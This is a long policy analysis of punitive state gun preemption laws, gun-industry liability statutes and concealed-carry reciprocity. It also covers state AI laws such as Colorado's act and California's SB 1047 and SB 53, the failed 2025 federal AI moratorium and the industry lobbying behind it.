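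## Penalties for cities and new state gun laws, 2005–2026

By 2005 most states barred local gun rules, but a city that passed one anyway usually lost only the ordinance. To challenge it, a gun owner had to pay for a lawsuit or disobey the ordinance and contest it as a defendant, while the council members who had passed it paid nothing. Gun groups wanted this changed, and several legislatures adopted punitive preemption, which enforces the bar through fines, lawsuits, removal from office or loss of funds. Meanwhile, gun control groups won repeals in two states, passed laws by ballot measure and persuaded legislatures to allow some of the kinds of lawsuits that Congress had blocked in 2005.

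### Florida fines the officials

Florida has reserved gun regulation to the state since 1987. NRA-ILA's *Florida Supreme Court Upholds Penalty Provision in State Preemption Statute* (2023) says that the legislature added penalties in 2011 because gun owners had needed so many lawsuits to get preempted ordinances struck down. There were three main ones:

- A court must fine an official up to $5,000 for a "knowing and willful" violation, and the city generally may not pay for that official's defence.
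- The governor may remove the official from office.
- A person or membership group harmed by a preempted rule may sue the city or county for up to $100,000 in damages, plus lawyers' fees, which the court may multiply.

Under the statute, the third penalty applies even if the city acted in good faith or on a lawyer's advice that the ordinance was legal.

After a gunman killed 17 people at a high school in Parkland in February 2018, thirty Florida municipalities, three counties and more than seventy elected officials challenged the penalties in court. They had not passed any of the ordinances they wanted, and they didn't dispute the state's power to preempt them. A trial judge struck down the penalties in 2019. The state did not appeal the part about removal from office, so the governor still cannot use that clause, according to Giffords' *Preemption of Local Laws in Florida*. The state appealed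 the rest and won 5–1 in the Florida Supreme Court.

Polston (2023), writing for the majority in *Fried v. State of Florida*, rejected two immunities the cities had claimed. The first was legislative immunity, the old rule that nobody can sue lawmakers over their votes. Polston wrote that for local officials in Florida this rule comes from judge-made common law, which the legislature can change by statute, and that the federal version protects only against federal claims. The second immunity covered discretionary government decisions, and Polston wrote that doing what a statute forbids is not a discretionary function. Justice Jorge Labarga, the lone dissenter, objected that a judge can't decide whether a vote was "knowing and willful" without examining a legislator's reasons for it, which the separation of powers forbids.

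Supporters of the penalties have a fair point that gun owners should not bear the cost of an illegal ordinance, as they did before 2011. But an award of lawyers' fees would have moved that cost to the city without fining anyone personally.

Ordinances that might be legal pose a harder problem. In their *Petitioners Joint Brief on Jurisdiction* (2021), the cities told the court that there had been "genuine disagreements and confusion" about what the state had preempted. Polston thought the exceptions were clear and that officials need only refrain from knowing violations. Two examples suggest that the exceptions are less clear than he thought. Florida's constitution lets each county require a background check and a waiting period of three to five days for local gun sales, but it took the cities' lawsuit to establish that counties could pass rules to enforce that power. The statute also allows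 a zoning rule that treats gun shops like other shops, unless the council designed it to restrict gun sales, so the same rule could be legal in one city and illegal in another.

Suppose a council's lawyer thinks a proposal has a 70 percent chance of surviving a court challenge. Without penalties, the council might pass it and let a court decide. With penalties, there is a 30 percent chance that the city has to pay damages and both sides' legal fees, and the lawyer's warning could later be used as evidence that members knew the risk. Members could also have to pay personally, even though any benefit would go to residents in general. Many councils would reasonably drop the proposal.

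The NRA claimed, in a text reposted by the Buckeye Firearms Association (2023), that the penalties "largely stopped localities from passing preempted ordinances". That is a supporter's claim, but it fits the conduct of the 33 local governments, which spent more than four years in court before passing anything. Nobody knows how many of the abandoned proposals would have been lawful, because courts don't rule on proposals that never become ordinances.

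### Arizona withholds the money, Kentucky makes it a crime

Arizona's 2016 law, SB 1487, penalizes cities through their budgets and covers ordinances on any subject, not only guns. Any state legislator may ask the attorney general to investigate a local ordinance. If the attorney general finds a violation and the city doesn't fix it within 30 days, the state treasurer withholds the city's share of state revenue. If the attorney general finds only that the ordinance may be illegal, the case goes to the state supreme court, and the law requires the city to post a bond equal to six months of that revenue.

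The first big test was Tucson, which required police to destroy guns they had seized, while state law required them to sell such guns. After one state representative complained, the case reached the Arizona Supreme Court, which ruled against Tucson in 2017 but did not decide whether the bond requirement was valid. The same year, the small town of Bisbee gave up its ban on plastic bags to protect its state revenue, so no court decided whether its charter had protected the ban.

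Kentucky amended its preemption law in 2012 so that a public servant who violates it commits official misconduct, a misdemeanor that can carry up to a year in jail. The law also lets people and groups sue the local government over a violation and recover their costs. After a gunman killed five people at a Louisville bank in 2023, Mayor Craig Greenberg could do little except ask the legislature to let the city set its own gun policy.

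Of the three, Arizona's law is probably the strongest deterrent. It applies without an injured plaintiff or proof of bad intent, and few councils would risk their police and fire budgets on a disputed reading of state law. The White House took a similar approach in 2025, when it threatened to withhold federal money over state AI laws.

### Colorado and Virginia

Boulder, Colorado, banned assault weapons and large magazines in 2018. On March 12, 2021, a county judge struck the bans down under the state's 2003 preemption law. Ten days later a gunman killed ten people at a Boulder supermarket. By June the legislature had passed and Governor Jared Polis had signed a bill that let local governments adopt gun laws stricter than the state's. Colorado became the first state to repeal a broad gun preemption law.

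The timing made a powerful argument for repeal, but the shooting is weak evidence about what Boulder's ban would have done, because the gunman bought his weapon in Arvada, a city the ban did not cover.

Colorado's legislators also addressed gun owners' best argument for uniform laws, that a traveller could commit a crime just by crossing a town line. Under the 2021 law, a city may impose criminal penalties only on someone who knew, or reasonably should have known, that the conduct was illegal there. Several towns around Boulder passed bans in 2022. A gun rights group sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked much of Superior's ban on Second Amendment grounds.

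Virginia's change in 2020 was narrower. The new law let localities ban guns in public buildings, parks and recreation centres and at events that need a permit, but it did not let them regulate sales or ownership. It came after a city employee killed twelve people in Virginia Beach in May 2019 and Democrats won both chambers of the legislature that November. Gun owners responded through local politics, and most Virginia counties passed resolutions declaring themselves "Second Amendment sanctuaries" that would not help enforce laws they considered unconstitutional.

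### Going round the legislature

Gun control groups also took proposals directly to voters. After Washington State's legislature failed to pass a bill requiring background checks on private gun sales, voters approved the requirement in 2014 with about 59 percent of the vote. They rejected a rival measure, backed by gun groups, that would have stopped the state from going beyond the federal standard. In 2018, Washington voters raised the minimum age for buying semi-automatic rifles. Nevada voters approved background checks in 2016 by less than one percentage point, while Maine voters rejected them. Oregon voters narrowly approved a permit requirement and a limit on magazine size in 2022, and opponents delayed the measure with lawsuits.

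Wealthy donors paid for much of this, and in Washington they far outspent the other side, so the results don't show what a volunteer campaign could do. About half the states have no citizens' initiative. The measures changed state law but left preemption in place, so Seattle got background checks without regaining the power to write its own gun rules.

Gun owners have also used the ballot, forcing a referendum in Massachusetts on the state's 2024 gun law. The vote was on whether to keep or repeal the law (CommonWealth Beacon, *Question 9*, 2026). Voters kept it in November 2026 (Smith, *Mass. just tackled 9 ballot questions*, 2026).

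### Reopening the lawsuits

The federal immunity act left an opening, known as the predicate exception, for suits over knowing violations of a statute "applicable to the sale or marketing" of guns. In 2008 the federal appeals court for New York, the Second Circuit, threw out New York City's suit against gun makers because the city had relied on a general public nuisance statute that didn't mention guns. The obvious response was to pass a public nuisance statute that specifically covered guns.

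A 2021 New York law requires gun companies to use "reasonable controls and procedures" to keep their products out of criminal hands, and bars them from knowingly or recklessly endangering the public through unreasonable sales or marketing. The state, cities and injured people can sue. *Second Circuit Tees Up Another 2A Case for SCOTUS* (2025), from the pro-gun news site Bearing Arms, lists nine other states with similar laws: California, Colorado, Connecticut, Delaware, Hawaii, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington. *United States Supreme Court Denies Cert in NSSF v. James*, from Everytown Law, the legal arm of a gun control group, says that plaintiffs under New York's law include survivors of the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo. The state attorney general has used the law against sellers of "ghost guns", which buyers assemble from kits without serial numbers.

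The U.S. Supreme Court first considered the exception in June 2025, in *Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Mexico had sued American gun makers for allegedly aiding and abetting illegal sales by dealers who supplied drug cartels. The court ruled unanimously for the companies. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that Mexico had plausibly alleged, at most, that the companies knew some unnamed dealers broke the law and failed to stop them, which is not enough to count as aiding a crime. She also doubted that Congress had meant the exception to be wide enough to defeat the act. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson added that the act was meant to leave gun regulation to legislatures, not to courts deciding tort suits. On that view, a state legislature that writes new duties for gun sellers is doing what Congress wanted.

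The National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, had sued New York in 2021 to strike down its law. The case, *National Shooting Sports Foundation v. James*, depended on the purpose of the exception. The association's lawyer, Lawrence Keane, said the law was "intended to evade the will of Congress", according to JURIST's *US federal appeals court upholds New York law* (2025). *Brief of Amici Curiae State of Montana and 23 Other States* (Knudsen, Corrigan and St. John, 2026) argues that New York used a statute to revive the vague common-law suits that Congress set out to stop. New York replied that its law governs the sale and marketing of guns, which is all the exception requires.

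The Second Circuit ruled for New York on July 10, 2025. Everytown Law's *Second Circuit Upholds New York's Landmark Gun Industry Accountability Law* reports that the judges found "some support" for each side's account in the act's stated purposes. They held that the law was not invalid on its face, meaning it has at least some lawful uses. Judge Dennis Jacobs agreed with the result, but called the law "a broad public nuisance statute" and left room for companies to argue that federal law blocks particular suits.

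On June 15, 2026, the Supreme Court declined to hear the association's appeal, which the NRA and several dozen Republican members of Congress had supported, according to Insurance Journal's *Supreme Court Nixes Challenge to New York Law* (2026). The refusal did not decide the merits, but it left the Second Circuit's ruling binding in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. The association says the ruling conflicts with decisions in the Ninth Circuit and the District of Columbia's highest court. New Jersey's law survived a challenge in 2023 only because an appeals court found the association had sued too soon.

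New York seems to have the stronger textual argument, since the act refers to statutes "applicable to" gun sales and doesn't specify how detailed they must be. The industry's concern about the act's purpose is still reasonable. If any state can restore negligence suits by passing a statute that says "reasonable", the immunity protects companies much less in ten states than its sponsors expected. The companies may do better in individual cases, where a plaintiff has to show which control was missing and how its absence led to the shooting.

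### Reciprocity, or carrying a home state's rules across the line

Gun groups also want Congress to override the states on permits to carry concealed handguns. A permit is valid in another state only if that state chooses to recognise it, and some states with strict gun laws recognise none. In 2013 New Jersey police arrested Shaneen Allen, a Philadelphia mother with a Pennsylvania permit, after she told an officer at a traffic stop that she had her gun with her. She faced a mandatory prison term of more than three years until prosecutors relented, and the governor later pardoned her.

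Under H.R. 38, the Constitutional Concealed Carry Reciprocity Act, anyone eligible to carry a concealed gun in one state could carry in any other state that lets its own residents do so. According to Gun Carrier's *H.R. 38 Concealed Carry Reciprocity Act* (2026), this would include people from the 29 states that now require no permit. The bill would preempt most state and local laws that interfere with this. It sets no national standard for training or eligibility, so a state with strict rules would have to let visitors carry even if they met only the rules of the most permissive state. Driving licences, which gun owners often cite as a comparison, differ because every state makes new drivers pass a test.

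The House passed an earlier version 231–198 in December 2017, but the Senate never voted on it. The NRA (2025) called the current bill bipartisan and its top priority after a House committee approved it 18–9 along party lines. LegiScan's *Constitutional Concealed Carry Reciprocity Act of 2025* (2025) lists 189 Republicans and one Democrat as sponsors. The bill has been ready for a full House vote since October 2025 but has not had one.

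President Trump said in June 2026 that his administration was working on reciprocity. Edwards (2026) wrote in *President Trump Says Administration Is 'Working' on National Right to Carry Reciprocity*, for Bearing Arms, that H.R. 38 had no chance while the Senate kept the filibuster, which in practice requires sixty votes, and that the Supreme Court had turned away two cases about carrying by non-residents. Edwards opposed a narrower Senate bill that August because it would have covered only former special-operations troops. Democrats then won both houses of Congress in November. Unless the outgoing Congress acts in its last weeks, H.R. 38 will expire in January 2027, and the next House is unlikely to revive it.

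### What studies can show about deaths

The study by Pagán and colleagues is useful here mainly for its limits. They used a program to search for the characteristics that best separated states with preemption from states without it, using 500 observations, one for each state in each year from 2009 to 2018. For guns, the program picked the rate of firearm deaths first. States with more gun deaths and more suicides were more likely to have preemption.

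That association could arise in at least two ways even if preemption caused no deaths. States where many people own guns tend to have more gun suicides, and their voters tend to favour preemption. And the only five states without gun preemption in 2018 (Connecticut, Hawaii, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York) all have strict state laws, which probably have much more effect than any city ordinance. The number of states with preemption barely changed over the ten years, so there was little to learn from. The method also predicts whether a state has a law in a given year, and can't show what happened after the state passed one.

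A before-and-after study of Colorado would be better, but each city has few gun deaths. At the national rate, a city of 100,000 people would have roughly 14 a year. A local law that prevented one death in ten would save one or two lives a year, while chance alone commonly moves the total by about four. Researchers would therefore need data from many cities over many years. They would also have to separate the effect of repeal from the effects of Colorado's new state laws and the national rise and fall in murders after 2020.

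The case that gun preemption leads to more deaths is indirect. Some gun laws, such as storage requirements, appear to reduce shootings, and preemption stops cities from passing them. The number of added deaths depends on how many cities would have passed such laws and how easily people could buy guns in the next town. The evidence on both points is thinner than it is for tobacco, where researchers could at least measure the smoke that workers breathed.

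### Why so few states have repealed it

Ten of the 25 state laws that preempted local smoke-free rules are no longer in force, while states have broadly repealed only one gun preemption law and partly repealed another. The most obvious reason is that the voters who helped the NRA win preemption are still there to defend it. About three in ten American adults own a gun, while the share who smoke has fallen from more than 40 percent in the 1960s to about one in ten.

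The constitutional right to bear arms also makes repeal worth less to its supporters. A city that regains power over smoking in bars can use it immediately, but one that regains power over guns can expect a federal lawsuit, as Superior found. Since 2022, the Supreme Court has also required gun laws to fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. A small town may well decide that it cannot afford to defend its law in court. The threat of a lawsuit deters cities somewhat as Florida's fines do, except that repealing a state law cannot remove it.

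Partisan sorting is only a partial explanation. Pagán and colleagues tested party control along with other characteristics, and their program could tell the states apart without it. Legislatures of both parties had passed gun preemption in the 1980s and 1990s, and heavily Democratic states such as California and Washington still had it in 2018. Sorting explains more of what has happened since. Republican legislatures don't want to repeal preemption, and Democratic ones that want stricter gun laws can now pass them for the whole state. Minnesota and Michigan did that in 2023, when Democrats controlled both state governments, and left preemption in place. Virginia's Democrats, who took full control after the 2025 elections, banned sales of many semi-automatic rifles and raised the age for buying guns to 21.

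Democrats won full control of Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin in November 2026, according to *The Blue Wave's Hidden Threat to Gun Owners* (Edwards, 2026). All five states had laws barring local gun rules in 2018, so their next sessions will show whether Democrats want to restore local power or only pass stricter state laws. Some cities have already sought that power. Philadelphia spent years challenging Pennsylvania's preemption law in court and lost in the state supreme court in 2024. In November 2025, the city council of St. Paul, Minnesota, passed an assault weapons ban that takes effect only if the legislature allows it.

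## State AI laws and the failed federal moratorium, 2023–July 2025

Tobacco companies and gun groups mostly asked state legislatures to override cities, whereas AI companies asked Congress to override the states, because the states had written most of the country's AI law. *Regulating AI* (2026) reports that the number of state AI laws grew from one in 2016 to more than 131 by 2024.

### What there was to preempt

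Other counts differ. Two New York University research centres counted 107 AI laws in 41 states in 2024 alone, according to Pluribus News' *Lawmakers passed 200+ tech laws in '24, report finds* (2024). *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, from the bill-tracking firm MultiState, counts 99 laws out of 635 bills that year. The totals depend on whether researchers include laws such as a budget that pays for AI training at a state university.

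Most of these laws were narrow. *The State of State Technology Policy* (2024), from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes a series of single-issue laws on copyright and on sexual and political deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, videos or recordings of real people. Only Colorado passed a comprehensive act that year, and broad bills failed in California and Connecticut.

In *Patchwork or Consensus*, Hayden (2026) examined 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. Eighty-two concerned deepfakes and 43 were budget laws. Only 33, in 12 states, put specific duties on companies that develop or use AI. Hayden concludes that the "patchwork" companies complain about barely exists. But the number of laws is a poor measure of their burden. A company that offers one model nationwide may have to build it to suit the strictest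 large state, so a single broad law in California could matter more than eighty deepfake laws.

### Colorado's act and California's vetoed bill

Colorado regulated AI by its use. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covers "high-risk" systems, meaning those that make or substantially influence decisions about jobs, schooling, loans, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. It was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. Developers would have to use reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which is unlawful unequal treatment or impact that results from the use of AI. They would also have to:

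- give business customers a summary of the training data, the system's known limits and how the developer had tested it for bias;
- publish a statement on how they manage the risk of discrimination;
- tell the attorney general and known customers within 90 days of learning that a system had probably caused discrimination.

Businesses using the systems also had duties, including assessing the systems' impact every year and letting rejected applicants appeal. The act exempted some firms with fewer than fifty employees from some of these duties. Only the attorney general could enforce it, and a developer that followed the paperwork rules would be presumed to have taken reasonable care.

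Governor Jared Polis signed the act "with reservations", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024), after the Consumer Technology Association and other industry groups had urged him to reject it. Polis had signed the repeal of Colorado's gun preemption law in 2021, but he wanted Congress to regulate AI. R Street Institute's *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates* quotes his request for "a needed cohesive federal approach" that would preempt differing state rules.

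The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) instead regulated models by size. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million, and to some costly modifications of them. It targeted "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a largely unsupervised model doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

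Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build in a way to shut it down completely, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm, and could not have released it if it posed an unreasonable risk of doing so. From 2026, outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. Developers would have had 72 hours to report safety incidents to the attorney general. The penalty for a violation that caused injury, property damage, or an imminent threat to public safety could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30 percent for later violations. For the cheapest model covered, that is about $10 million and $30 million.

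Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that it covered only the largest models, ignored whether a system was used in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security. He did not accept that AI regulation should be left to Washington, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing.

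The veto therefore gave the companies a win on the merits of one bill but left the state free to try again. Colorado had already regulated risky uses, roughly as Newsom recommended, and industry groups had fought that too.

### What companies asked the White House for

In January 2025 President Trump ordered his staff to write an AI Action Plan, and the White House invited public comments. Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*, from a newsletter critical of the industry, quotes the main filings:

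| Filer | Request on state laws | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Preemption | A national framework that is "purely voluntary" |
| Google | Preemption | "a unified national framework for frontier AI models" |
| Meta | Preemption of laws that conflict with the administration's "pro-innovation agenda" | None mentioned |
| Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm | A federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development" | None mentioned |
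| TechNet, a trade association | A moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models | To last "until national standards are adopted" |

Amazon complained of a growing patchwork but did not explicitly ask for preemption. Microsoft and Anthropic did not mention the subject. However, Anthropic belongs to TechNet, along with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, so its trade association was asking for preemption even though Anthropic itself had not. Membership alone doesn't show that a company agrees with everything its association requests.

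The requests from Andreessen Horowitz and TechNet concerned how companies build models. They would have blocked a bill like SB 1047 but probably not a law against political deepfakes. Google and TechNet also expected federal standards. Congress later considered a broader moratorium without federal standards.

The idea predated the filings. Obsolete traces it to Adam Thierer, an analyst at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank with some funding from Google and Amazon, who proposed a "learning period moratorium" in May 2024. In December a bipartisan House task force on AI floated preemption combined with a strong federal standard. Its Republican co-chair, Jay Obernolte, said in February 2025, "We can't preempt something with nothing." He later became one of the moratorium's main supporters in the House.

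### Model bills and state limits on cities

The industry's allies were also active in the states. Montana enacted the first "right to compute" law in April 2025. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) describes it as affirming a fundamental right to own and use computing resources, including AI tools, based on the state constitution's protections for property and free expression. The law lets the government restrict that right only narrowly and only where a compelling public interest requires it. It also requires a risk management policy where AI controls critical infrastructure. ALEC, whose model gun bill many legislators had copied, offers a model Right to Compute Act based on the same test.

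A law like Montana's is weaker than a ceiling in that the state legislature can still pass a strict AI law whenever it has the votes. One legislature cannot bind the next, as California's campaigners learned with AB 13. Montana's statute mainly restrains cities, counties and state agencies, which would have to defend in court any limit they put on computing.

Texas used ordinary preemption in House Bill 149, which Governor Greg Abbott signed in June 2025. The law voids city and county rules on AI systems and bars, among other things, AI systems designed to encourage self-harm or crime. Its combination of modest statewide duties and a ban on local ones resembles the clean indoor air acts of the 1980s. Texas had little local law to override, but cities elsewhere had begun to act. New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and Portland, Oregon, restricts private businesses'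 use of facial recognition in places open to the public.

### Ten years, then five, then nothing

House Republicans put the moratorium into their budget package, the One Big Beautiful Bill. The moratorium would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. Hung (2026) notes in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the text covered every "political subdivision" as well as the states, so Portland's ordinance was at risk too. The House made exceptions for laws that helped companies deploy AI, laws that applied to all technologies alike, and criminal penalties. It passed the package by one vote on May 22, 2025.

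Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate with a simple majority. The Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions that have little to do with the budget, and a ban on state laws spends no money. Senator Ted Cruz of Texas therefore tied the moratorium to the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), a $42.5 billion fund for extending internet service, and added $500 million to the program. Congress had used federal funding in a similar way in 1992, when the Synar amendment put states' drug-treatment money at risk.

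Commentators disagreed about how Cruz's June 5 text worked. Haykel (2025), in *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, understood it as withholding broadband money from states that regulated AI. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, thought it would bind every state, even those that declined the money.

The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, surprised lobbyists on June 21 by finding that the provision complied with the Byrd rule. She reopened the question five days later, and the sponsors clarified that a state would risk its share of the $42.5 billion only if it accepted some of the new $500 million.

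That was a bad bargain for most states. An even split among fifty states would give each one $10 million of the new money and $850 million of the existing fund, so a state would have risked about 85 times what it stood to gain. The pressure was also uneven. Obsolete notes that Montana and New York were due similar amounts from the fund, but Montana's equalled 22 percent of its state budget and New York's 0.3 percent. California and New York, whose bills worried AI companies most, could have turned down the new money and kept their laws, so by late June the moratorium probably could no longer have achieved its backers' main aim.

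Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had asked her party's leaders to remove the provision. On June 29 she agreed to a compromise with Cruz that cut the ban to five years and exempted state laws on child sexual abuse material, children's online safety, and people's names, voices and likenesses. But even an exempted law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so a company could have challenged in court any child-safety law it found too costly. Obsolete, citing the legal think tank Institute for Law & AI, reported that the wording seemed not to protect the laws it was meant to save.

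Blackburn withdrew from the deal the next day. Until Congress passed its own protections for children and privacy, she said, "we can't block states from making laws that protect their citizens." In the early hours of July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

### Which laws it would have voided

Public Citizen, a consumer group, estimated that the moratorium would have blocked at least 200 state laws, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). The group included laws on deepfakes and self-driving vehicles. Haykel, writing for Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours AI regulation, rated sixteen laws one by one:

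| Haykel's rating | Laws | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely void (6) | Colorado's act; Illinois laws on AI in hiring and in video interviews; Utah's disclosure law; California laws on labelling AI content and on training data | They place duties directly on people who build or use AI |
| Possibly void (8) | Texas's privacy act; New York, Connecticut and Utah laws on minors and social media; Tennessee's act on voices and likenesses; Wisconsin and Virginia laws on synthetic media; Maine's limits on officials' use of facial recognition | They affect AI incidentally, or regulate what it produces, or also cover other technologies |
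| Unlikely to be void (2) | California and New Hampshire laws on state agencies' own use of AI | They do not regulate AI in interstate commerce |

Half of the sixteen are in the uncertain group, mostly because of the definitions. An "automated decision system" was any process using statistical modelling or data analytics that issued a score, classification or recommendation to influence a human decision. Social media feeds arguably fit that description, though Haykel doubted that the sponsors meant to cover them. The exception for generally applicable laws was also hard to apply. Tennessee's ELVIS Act added voices to an older statute protecting people's names and likenesses, so it was a general law that happened to cover AI if a court looked at the whole statute, but an AI law if the court looked only at the 2024 amendment.

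The Senate text also dropped the House's exception for criminal law. Alvarez, of the Center for American Progress, which opposed the moratorium, warned that this could have stopped Utah from enforcing its ban on AI-generated child sexual abuse images. She also argued that the moratorium would have unconstitutionally barred states from setting rules for their own judges' use of AI. *Murphy* lends that argument some support, because a rule for judges does not regulate private actors. But Haykel's reading of the interstate commerce limit suggests that such rules might have survived anyway.

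An estimate that the moratorium would have affected 200 laws is defensible on the broadest reading, but on a narrow reading it might have affected only a few dozen. The difference would have mattered because private companies could have sued over any of the disputed laws.

### The case for a pause

Supporters had a reasonable argument that national rules could spare small firms high compliance costs and legal confusion. Haykel, who opposed the text, accepted this point. Reason Foundation's *Governor Polis signed Colorado's restrictive AI law but supports a federal moratorium* cites an estimate of about $20,000 per company in the first year for a California rule similar to Colorado's law. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a start-up facing a dozen such laws might struggle. Polis's office told the foundation that he supported preempting state law "for several years to give Congress time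 to figure this out". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that a detailed law could be out of date before regulators finished writing it.

The moratorium's supporters had weak evidence that state laws conflicted. When Obsolete asked for an example of two AI laws that no company could obey at once, Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that supported the moratorium, pointed to 57 different definitions of AI in state legislation. Differing definitions raise legal costs but don't make compliance impossible. Some apparent conflicts also aren't real. For example, Colorado would have required businesses to keep hiring data that Californians could ask them to delete, but California's privacy law lets a company keep data that another law requires it to hold.

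Supporters also cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily stopped states from taxing internet access. Alvarez replied that the act covered one well-defined activity. A ban on nearly all regulation of AI would have reached hiring, health care, housing and elections.

### Who opposed it, and why

The moratorium drew opposition from groups that agreed on little else. Forty state attorneys general, from both parties, wrote that it would void laws they enforced against deepfakes, scam calls and rent-setting algorithms. About 260 state legislators from all fifty states signed a letter defending their power to respond to new harms. Seventeen Republican governors objected. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, pointed to child-safety laws he had signed. Child-safety groups feared losing limits on chatbots and on AI-generated sexual images of minors, and more than 140 civil society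 groups signed a letter organised by Demand Progress.

Populist conservatives opposed the moratorium. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri objected to special treatment for large technology companies. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who had voted for the House bill, said she would vote against it if it came back with the moratorium, because that meant "destroying federalism for 10 years". The House Freedom Caucus and the Heritage Foundation's advocacy arm also opposed the moratorium.

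AI safety groups, including the Future of Life Institute, instead wanted states to be able to pass bills on catastrophic risk like SB 1047. New York's legislature passed such a bill, the RAISE Act, in June while the Senate was still debating the moratorium. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in the *New York Times* that the moratorium was "far too blunt an instrument" and would leave the country with neither state action nor a national policy.

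### Why it failed

Opposition to the moratorium was narrower than the 99–1 vote suggests. Cruz voted to strike his own provision. Removing it took 51 votes, so if all 47 Democrats and independents voted to remove it, four Republicans were enough. Blackburn, Hawley and Rand Paul of Kentucky had already asked for its removal, and two other Republicans had voiced concerns. Once Blackburn dropped the compromise, the moratorium was almost certain to fail, and its remaining supporters had little to gain by defending it in a recorded vote.

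Alvarez attributes the moratorium's defeat to its drafting and the budget procedure, and says the Senate did not reject overriding state AI laws. This is a concession from an opponent, who had more reason to present the vote as a rejection of preemption. The record partly supports her. To satisfy the Byrd rule, Cruz had to attach the moratorium to broadband money, which alarmed rural states and made the text hard to explain. But the procedure also helped him by letting the moratorium advance without Democratic votes, in a bill that Republican leaders were determined to pass. An ordinary bill would have needed sixty votes and probably would not have got as far.

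The lack of a federal standard seems to have mattered more. Blackburn, whose vote the sponsors had rewritten the text to win, gave it as her reason. Amodei made the same complaint, and Obernolte had predicted the problem in February. Legislators who voted for tobacco preemption could usually point to a weak statewide rule, but senators who supported the AI moratorium had nothing similar. But a standard would not have satisfied everyone. Hawley and Greene objected to helping technology companies or overriding states at all, and the safety groups would have wanted to know how strict it was.

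The moratorium's breadth also united groups against it. TechNet's narrower proposal, to pause only laws on frontier model development, would have given musicians, parents and most attorneys general little reason to get involved. An anonymous lobbyist who opposed the moratorium told Obsolete that companies disagreed about tactics. The lobbyist said that it came mainly from Andreessen Horowitz and that larger firms feared looking greedy, though they all wanted the result. The *Financial Times* reported that a lobbyist for Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft was pushing for it, and American Edge, a Meta-funded group, told reporters it was spending at least a million dollars on ads supporting it.

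The companies also lost potential allies because the ban was part of Trump's main domestic bill. In 2024 Nancy Pelosi and other prominent California Democrats had helped them defeat SB 1047, but no Democrat in Congress wanted to save any part of that bill. Cruz promised to bring the moratorium back, but outside a budget bill he would need at least seven Democratic votes even if every Republican senator supported him.

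## Executive action and new federal AI bills, July 2025–December 2026

### State laws after the moratorium

After the Senate struck the moratorium 99–1, states kept passing AI laws. On September 29, 2025, Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, but SB 53 is much milder. It requires developers to publish how they manage the risks their models pose and to follow the published plan. It does not require them to build in a shutdown switch, hire outside auditors or hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

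SB 53 covers companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations, the same threshold as SB 1047, and places the heaviest duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These "large frontier developers" must publish a framework explaining how they test for and address catastrophic risks, and how they protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. Every frontier developer must publish a report when releasing a new or substantially changed model, and must tell the state about serious safety incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

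The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest "large" developer. SB 1047 would have allowed ten times that amount for a first violation involving the cheapest model it covered.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June was stricter. It would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after its sponsors agreed to amendments that replaced much of the text with California's. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, describes the main differences.

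| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework and model reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Ownership details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation |

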